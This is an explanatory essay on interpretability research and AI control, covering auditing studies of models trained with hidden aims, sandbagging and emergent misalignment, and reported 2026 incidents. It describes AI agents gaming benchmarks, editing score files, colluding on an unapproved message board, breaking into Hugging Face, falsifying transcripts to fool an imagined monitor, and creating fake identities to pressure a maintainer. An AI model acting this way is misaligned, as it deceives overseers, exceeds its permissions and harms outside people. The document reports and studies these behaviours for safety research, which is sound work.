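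Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that "returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent", which goes too far even for 2025. In the swap from Texas to California, researchers correctly predicted how a commercial model would behave, although this was not a safety measure. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather fund representation engineering, a method that Hendrycks helped to develop. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. This method also involves examining and changing the model's internals, so the dispute is about how much detail people need. Like Watt's customers, Hendrycks and Hiscott are betting that people can control a system with only a coarse description of it.

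### Where the target stands in late 2026

Since then, Anthropic's researchers have moved towards tools that produce written explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second receives the first's internal activity and writes an explanation of it in English. The third tries to rebuild the activity from that explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activity resembles the original. The technical account is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Kantamneni is also listed first on the study that found simple methods as good as sparse autoencoders.

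Anthropic used the tool before it released two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's explanations showed signs 16 per cent of the time that the model recognised it was being tested, although the model never wrote this down. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26 per cent. In conversations with ordinary users who had agreed to share their data, it was below 1 per cent, which suggests that the tool does not report such suspicion regardless of context.

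The explanations can still be wrong. Training rewards text that lets the third copy rebuild the activity, whether or not the text is true. One explanation mentioned phrases about a white jacket that were not in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch that kind of error by looking at the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's intentions that way. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long transcript.

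In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced a way of reading models that needs fewer resources. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the "J-lens" finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can then list the patterns active at any moment. During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false figures.

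With the same tool, researchers studied a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to suspicion of a test, it sometimes blackmailed the executive. *The Story So Far*, a September 2026 survey of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the rate at 7 per cent. The model's restraint had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which its behaviour alone had not revealed. This finding is one of the better arguments for Amodei's programme, although the patterns that the J-lens can read account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

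Developers can identify a concept inside a model without knowing what will happen if they change it. *The Story So Far* reports that Anthropic found features for security risks and unsafe code active when Mythos Preview tried to give itself more access to a computer than it was allowed. Suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, even though their labels suggested that it would help. The features had apparently helped restrain the model.

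Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a goal from February 2026, due on 1 October, to use interpretability in assessments of new models in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had moderate confidence in the parts of the goal that involved interpretability, partly because that work might not be ready by a new model's release, and high confidence in the rest.

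On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. Anthropic had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It did not set a new alignment goal and said it would reflect on which goals were most useful.

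The 2027 target requires more than routine use. In one test, auditors without access to the training data had to identify the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 per cent without them. That is a large improvement on a deliberately difficult problem, but still far from reliably detecting most problems. *The Story So Far* judges that the tools help "around the edges". Evan Hubinger said in September that auditing was getting really hard, which fits that judgement. He also called for new techniques, which suggests that he thought the programme worthwhile but the existing tools insufficient.

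Amodei also predicted that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI was dangerous, which has held up less well. The strongest public evidence of 2026 came from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and investigators learned what those agents were doing largely from their actions and visible reasoning.

### What to fund first

Amodei made three recommendations. He wanted more researchers to work on interpretability at Anthropic, at rival companies and in universities. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before a release. He did not want governments to require scans, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also wanted controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He thought these could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part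 of which they could use to let interpretability catch up.

The last recommendation works only if companies are willing to slow down once they have the lead, and Amodei doubted they would. In a footnote he compared resisting the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He also had a commercial interest in the outcome, which he partly acknowledged by writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors.

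Nanda would start with a model's visible reasoning, because another AI system can easily read it and look for signs of bad intent. A commenter who works on containment thought that the models people most need to control might reason in ways nobody can read, and preferred safeguards that limit what a model can do regardless of how it reasons. The commenter also said that interpretability might not convince anyone else that a model is deceptive, and does not obviously help a company that wants to keep using a model it already distrusts.

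Concerns about visible reasoning became more pressing in September 2026, when critics accused OpenAI of making design choices in GPT-6 that seemed to weaken it. According to *The Story So Far*, some people proposed interpretability as a substitute, but specialists in the field said it was not good enough yet. If visible reasoning does become less informative, the case for funding interpretability gets stronger, but so does the case for containment, which doesn't depend on visible reasoning or interpretability.

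An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that people can probably achieve whatever they want from interpretability better without it. This fairly described how sparse autoencoders compared with simpler tools in 2025. It fits the work on test recognition less well, because if a model suspects it is being tested but never writes that down, the suspicion is hard to detect from its words. Behavioural researchers could still make their tests more realistic, as Anthropic also did for Mythos Preview.

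Other researchers would change the models themselves. OpenAI has trained sparse networks in a way that makes them easier to read, and Melo and colleagues want developers to build guarantees into a system from the start. Hendrycks and Hiscott would judge these programmes, like any other, by their results. So far the most readable designs are much smaller than the models that worry people, so funding this work would provide little protection in the next year or two. It would make more sense to someone who expected superintelligence to arrive later, or who could delay it.

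More time would help every one of these programmes, which is the main argument for slowing AI development directly. Nanda lists not building superintelligence among the few options he sees. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction since Amodei's essay. In October 2026 it committed to publishing proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explaining why it had not. Its reason was that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than safety measures. Automated researchers might also speed up interpretability, but Nanda would probably have them work on overseeing other AI systems first.

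## Two experiments on whether looking inside a model improves control

If the weak reading of premise 3 is right, people who know more about what happens inside a model should be better at finding and correcting its faults. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting a fault in a model and having four teams look for it. A month earlier, another group had accidentally found a different fault, which researchers have since tried to explain and undo.

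### A hidden aim and four teams of auditors

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second AI system that grades answers in place of a person. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them, much as a student learns to write long essays for an examiner who likes them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the aim of exploiting these biases. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models and rewarded it for exploiting some of them. Then they trained it not to reveal its aim when questioned. Anthropic later trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in the same stages so that outsiders could study the result.

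The aim produced dozens of odd habits. Anthropic's examples include putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. These habits look unrelated unless you know that the model did whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. It also exploited biases it had read about but never been rewarded for exploiting. This is the main reason to think it had learned a general aim rather than a list of tricks.

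Four teams then searched the model for problems without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams could examine its weights and internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, as a customer would. The three teams with fuller access found the aim, but the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal it.

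The winners had two advantages over the losers, so we can't tell from the game which one mattered. The difference is important for premise 3 because searching the training data shows how developers trained a model but reveals little about how the model works.

Human auditors can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents as the auditors instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the aim in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and data search were both key to finding the aim. Anthropic had developed the agents on this model, so the rates may overstate how well the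 agents would do on other models.

Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders comes closest to separating the two advantages. The auditors examined the same model but had no training data to search, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also kept that data out of the tools' training. Most attempts failed, but the tools still made success several times more likely, so internal access helps by itself.

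Developers have training data that outsiders lack, but they may still need internal access. The data in this game included documents that practically spelled out the aim, whereas a model that picked up the same aim from millions of graded answers would leave no such document to find. Something like this may already happen. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used these tools during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader when neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

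### Fifty-six models with secrets

One model with one secret is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Four models had each behaviour, one for every combination of two ways to teach it (example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it) and two ways to train the model not to confess. The stricter of these last two methods penalised confessions directly.

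The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI agent that could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, so each rate below comes from almost 900 runs.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
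| A helper model sets up many chats in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from a standard automated test of behaviour | 30.9% |
| Strengthening an internal pattern linked to honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without looking inside the model. They rely on the models having learned to keep their secrets only when answering as an assistant. For example, one model had learned to flatter Anthropic's staff. When the auditor had it write the user's side of the chat, it tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic.

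The five tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had the same mild training but had learned from example conversations. They lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the stricter training. These results are discouraging for using the tools on a model that conceals its aims well.

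A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". One of their models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. Another tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The gap depends partly on the auditor's skill, so it might narrow with better agents.

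The sparse autoencoders did have one clear success. The plain agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the autoencoder discovered it in 8. With each of two outside tools, the agent discovered it in 15.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether tools that look inside a model help when the model's explanation of its decisions is missing or false. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no by a hidden rule, such as "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70". Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest weren't trained to explain it. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

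When a model explained itself truthfully, asking the model worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When the explanation was false or missing, tools that use calculus to measure how strongly each input fact affects the answer improved predictions by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs gave no reliable benefit. An auditor of a dishonest model would face false or missing explanations, and a gain of that size would help only a little.

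Auditors sometimes do well without looking inside a model. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated tester classified all five correctly within two hours. The tester had produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. In its summary, it identified only one saboteur and missed clear evidence against the other two among the thousands of transcripts. The person found that evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and one of them wrote in its visible reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

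Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is much harder to detect from behaviour because a weak answer looks like a lack of ability. In a game with ten models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who could only observe behaviour failed to identify the sandbaggers. Sparse autoencoders and some other internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have let the auditors win the game.

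### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. To test this, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviour from models that nobody had tampered with. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

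The researchers gathered many such cases and asked another AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's internal activity), natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three tools improved the predictions, even for stronger agents, and the result held for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Karvonen and colleagues had helped build two of the tools, so bias against the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

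They suggest that planted faults stand out because training on one narrow subject fills a model with concepts unrelated to the conversation. If concepts related to chocolate seem to be active in a model when the user has asked about tax, an auditor knows where to look. The cause of a natural fault, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt. The tools reported the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Natural language autoencoders explicitly stated the link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered.

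The way researchers plant the fault can also bias results against internal tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the original training had left many of the *Pando* models worse at ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of these models more gently. One simple internal tool then tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. Some of the poor results in *Pando* may therefore reflect damaged models. Such damage cannot explain the poor results in Karvonen's study, which used ordinary models.

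The study is limited because it tested the internal tools on questions that can be answered without them. Anyone with access to Gemma can rename the inputs and see what happens, and a full investigation costs a dollar or two. Auditors want internal tools for questions that changing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The tools' failure on the easier questions is a reason to be wary of their answers to the harder ones, but it is indirect evidence.

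The audits give mixed support to the weak reading. Auditors with more information found more, but so far knowledge of a model's training and clever testing of its behaviour have helped more than knowledge of its mechanism.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

An audit only finds a fault, and control also requires correcting it. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues described a fault that researchers can use to test both steps. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes but did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

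The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that they had fixed in advance. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in January 2026, the most affected model gave misaligned answers up to half the time. A smaller model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, did so only about 2 to 5 per cent of the time in a 2026 replication.

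In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it to teach a class on security. A model trained on these examples stayed largely normal. Since the code was the same in both cases, it could not have caused the change alone. The two sets of examples differed in what the answers implied about whoever wrote them.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that the researchers discovered the result by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones, which those researchers found very surprising. This is evidence for the weak reading, because the researchers who ran the experiment had chosen every training example and knew the exact fine-tuning procedure, yet did not foresee how it would change the model's behaviour.

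### The toxic persona

Four months later, researchers at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they first showed that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance produced the effect too, as code had. A model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that had only been given higher scores for wrong answers. A score carries very little information, which suggested that the training was drawing on something already in the model.

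The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, strengthened each one in the normal GPT-4o, and kept the ten that most reliably made it misbehave. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

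The feature also gave an early signal. The researchers varied the proportion of bad examples in the training data. Models began to misbehave in tests when 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5 per cent bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero. This is the best evidence in either experiment that looking inside a model can improve control, because the signal would let developers inspect the data before the behaviour got worse.

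It has two weaknesses as a warning system. First, a developer who saw the signal at 5 per cent would not know whether the model was fine or already dangerous in some untested way. Second, the researchers found the feature by looking for the cause of misbehaviour they already knew about. When they repeated the search without that knowledge, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona still ranked among the 100 features that increased most. An auditor would have had to pick it out of those 100, which is feasible, but the researchers did not test whether one could.

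Correcting the model was easy. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on the 6,000 insecure examples, and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Training it on good health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

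None of this retraining used the toxic persona feature. A developer who had never heard of the feature, but had noticed the bad behaviour, could have tried training on good examples and seen that it worked. Health authorities dealt with aspirin and Reye's syndrome in a similar way. Understanding the mechanism helped researchers notice and explain the problem, but they fixed it by changing the training data.

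### Why a lesson about code spreads

According to OpenAI, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including unpleasant ones, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers, because that is an easy way to reduce the training error. Those characters then also influence the model's answers on other subjects, such as dictators and bank robbery.

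An example with invented numbers shows why the teaching requests make such a difference. Suppose that 1 in 100 programmers is malicious, and that malicious programmers hide a security hole in half of their programs, while other programmers leave a hole in 1 per cent of theirs. A hole is then 50 times as likely from a malicious programmer, so one insecure program changes the odds of malice from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 per cent. A second raises the probability to 96 per cent. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer will supply it, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. Training can push a model in the same direction without the model doing this calculation.

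*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), by a single independent researcher, reports the most direct test of this idea that year. Nadaf used a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave. The model read the same answer twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, with about 650 times the overlap expected by chance.

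Nadaf then removed the pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the operation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

where *h* is the activity before and *h*′ the activity after. If *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0): the part along *u* disappears and the rest stays as it was. With the pattern removed, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the pattern to the untouched model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

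So the pattern existed before the bad training, and the bad training depended on it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they were able to use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become.

However, Nadaf's account rests on one fairly small model. When Nadaf fine-tuned that model on the code datasets, the teaching version produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure version. The contrast that the account is supposed to explain therefore appeared only as a small difference in the first step of training, not in the model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* objects more generally that explanations of this type depend on subjective choices about which internal patterns to manipulate, and *Not All Misalignment Is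 Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

The practical results also fall short of a usable control. Removing the pattern during training blocked the narrow lesson along with the broad one, so a company could not use this to teach a model something useful without the side effects. Nadaf could locate the pattern and switch it on and off, but the misaligned tendency survived three different ways of editing the weights after training.

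Emergent misalignment is unusually easy to study. A few thousand training examples can produce it, a handful of questions can reveal it, and the models that have it do not hide it. Wang and colleagues caution that a little retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment. The models in the audit for a hidden aim and in *AuditBench* were harder to examine because they had learned not to confess. But concealment may itself leave traces. *When are concealment features learned* reports 43 features in Anthropic's open copy of the audited model that were consistently more active while the model was hiding something. Nobody had trained that model to disguise its internal activity, and a system that could do so would be a much harder test of every tool described here.

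## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The faults in those experiments stayed inside laboratories. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI has published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an outside inquiry in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models and let it remove non-public details from their report.

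### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve secret data, called a flag. The instructions said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block cyberattacks in its products, to find out the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

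About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and 198 of its tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the discussion. A persistent agent that can't do its task and has plenty of time tends to look for another way to pass.

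Within hours, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second AI system would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but most of what the agents did over the next few days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool it.

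### How the agents organised themselves

The agents communicated through an internal service that OpenAI had provided only to supply them with software. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

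One agent with a large computing budget became an organiser, and while it was active it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work originating with it. The agents also developed rules for managing shared files and vetoing one another's plans, but these did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none, and went ahead.

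Some agents gave up their chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably end their runs but might help the others learn something about the scoring. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then decided that the information was worth more to the others.

On 10 July agents began trying to get into Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the benchmark was scored. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. This figure is weak evidence about agents that never found the board, because those that did were usually looking for ways to cheat.

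In their visible reasoning, the agents often stated that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using unauthorized access. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first complied. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

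### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, and Hugging Face detected the attack first.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another. An internal team at OpenAI observes some of this. |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert leads them to discover that agents have gained administrator control of the software service. OpenAI takes it offline. |
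| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19 July | A third alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, and tells Hugging Face. |
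| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident to the public. |

The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the service as a message board, but in early July the incident response leaders did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack had affected its own data. The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and only the investigation that followed connected this to the attack on Hugging Face.

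OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and began rebuilding the systems the models had compromised. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it.

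The longer-term changes mostly concern isolation and supervision. OpenAI is restricting what its research systems can reach on a network and putting more than one barrier around risky tests. It has also extended automated monitoring of visible reasoning, previously concentrated on internal coding work, to the training and testing of its most capable models. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also setting thresholds for stepping in when a model's behaviour gets worse during training.

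### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and visible reasoning, many of them millions of word fragments long. A million fragments takes about 50 hours to read, so if every transcript were that long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

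They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch their analysts lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

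Some of the records were also false. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show something other than what they had done, in order to fool the examiner they imagined. At least 96 transcripts contained such falsifications. All the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better falsifications that they had missed.

Within these limits, the investigation established fairly well what the agents did, when, and what reasons they wrote down. An AI analyst classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 21 in helping other agents. Nobody checked these classifications in detail.

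The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how to correct it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the AI analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. This gap bears directly on control because the attack had already lost much of its force, for unexplained reasons, by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

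### Mechanism, behaviour or supervision

Much of this looks like ordinary engineering failure. OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not do, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service, and ran them without safeguards it uses in its products. Its staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue. Explaining these mistakes does not require a theory of what goes on in an AI's mind, and the same precautions would make sense against a human intruder. Hugging Face shut the attackers out a week before anyone connected them with OpenAI. OpenAI says "least privilege" and isolation are as vital as ever. Both resemble what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended when they argued that AI is a normal technology.

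OpenAI's own tests support this view. The company reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same benchmark when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. However, OpenAI's safeguards had failed, it designed these tests after it knew how the attack had gone, and the outside investigators did not assess the results.

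The engineering view has a weakness because it requires people to know what they are guarding against. In early July OpenAI treated the compromise of its software service as a break-in, so it blocked the vulnerable routes, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. That was a sensible response to a software flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to look for ways around them. Within about a day they were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw. If OpenAI had understood how this model behaved when it got stuck, it would have had good reason not to restart the tests so soon.

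OpenAI could have known this during training, because the evidence was in the models' visible reasoning, which people or other AI systems could have read at the time. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack, it found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one case, a model that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. During one of the runs, the overall frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

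The agents wrote down what they were doing, so ignorance of the mechanism is a weaker explanation for the attack itself than for any failure to prevent similar behaviour in future. Nobody has explained why a model that can identify an action as out of bounds still takes it. OpenAI believes its models learned in training to collaborate through an approved tool, then did the same through unapproved channels. That is plausible, but it is a guess, much like the early guesses about why insecure code made a model malicious. Without a tested explanation, OpenAI may train away the behaviours it found and miss others with the same cause.

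*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, concludes from the attack that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control them reliably. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also used the incident as a warning. One attack can't establish such a trend. OpenAI was able to stop its tests soon after it began to investigate the July 19 alert. Until then, it hadn't known it needed to. On the evidence so far, the attack could happen and go unnoticed at OpenAI for so long because supervision was poor, and OpenAI thought it was safe to restart because it didn't understand the model's behaviour well enough.

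### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. It was also running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data, and the developers' filters were again off. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which was its normal practice at the time.

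According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

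This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, the set-up was partly at fault. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. But the agent also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain its behaviour.

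Anthropic's Claude models had already caused similar trouble by getting into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, which relied on an AI agent and covered about 141,000 transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

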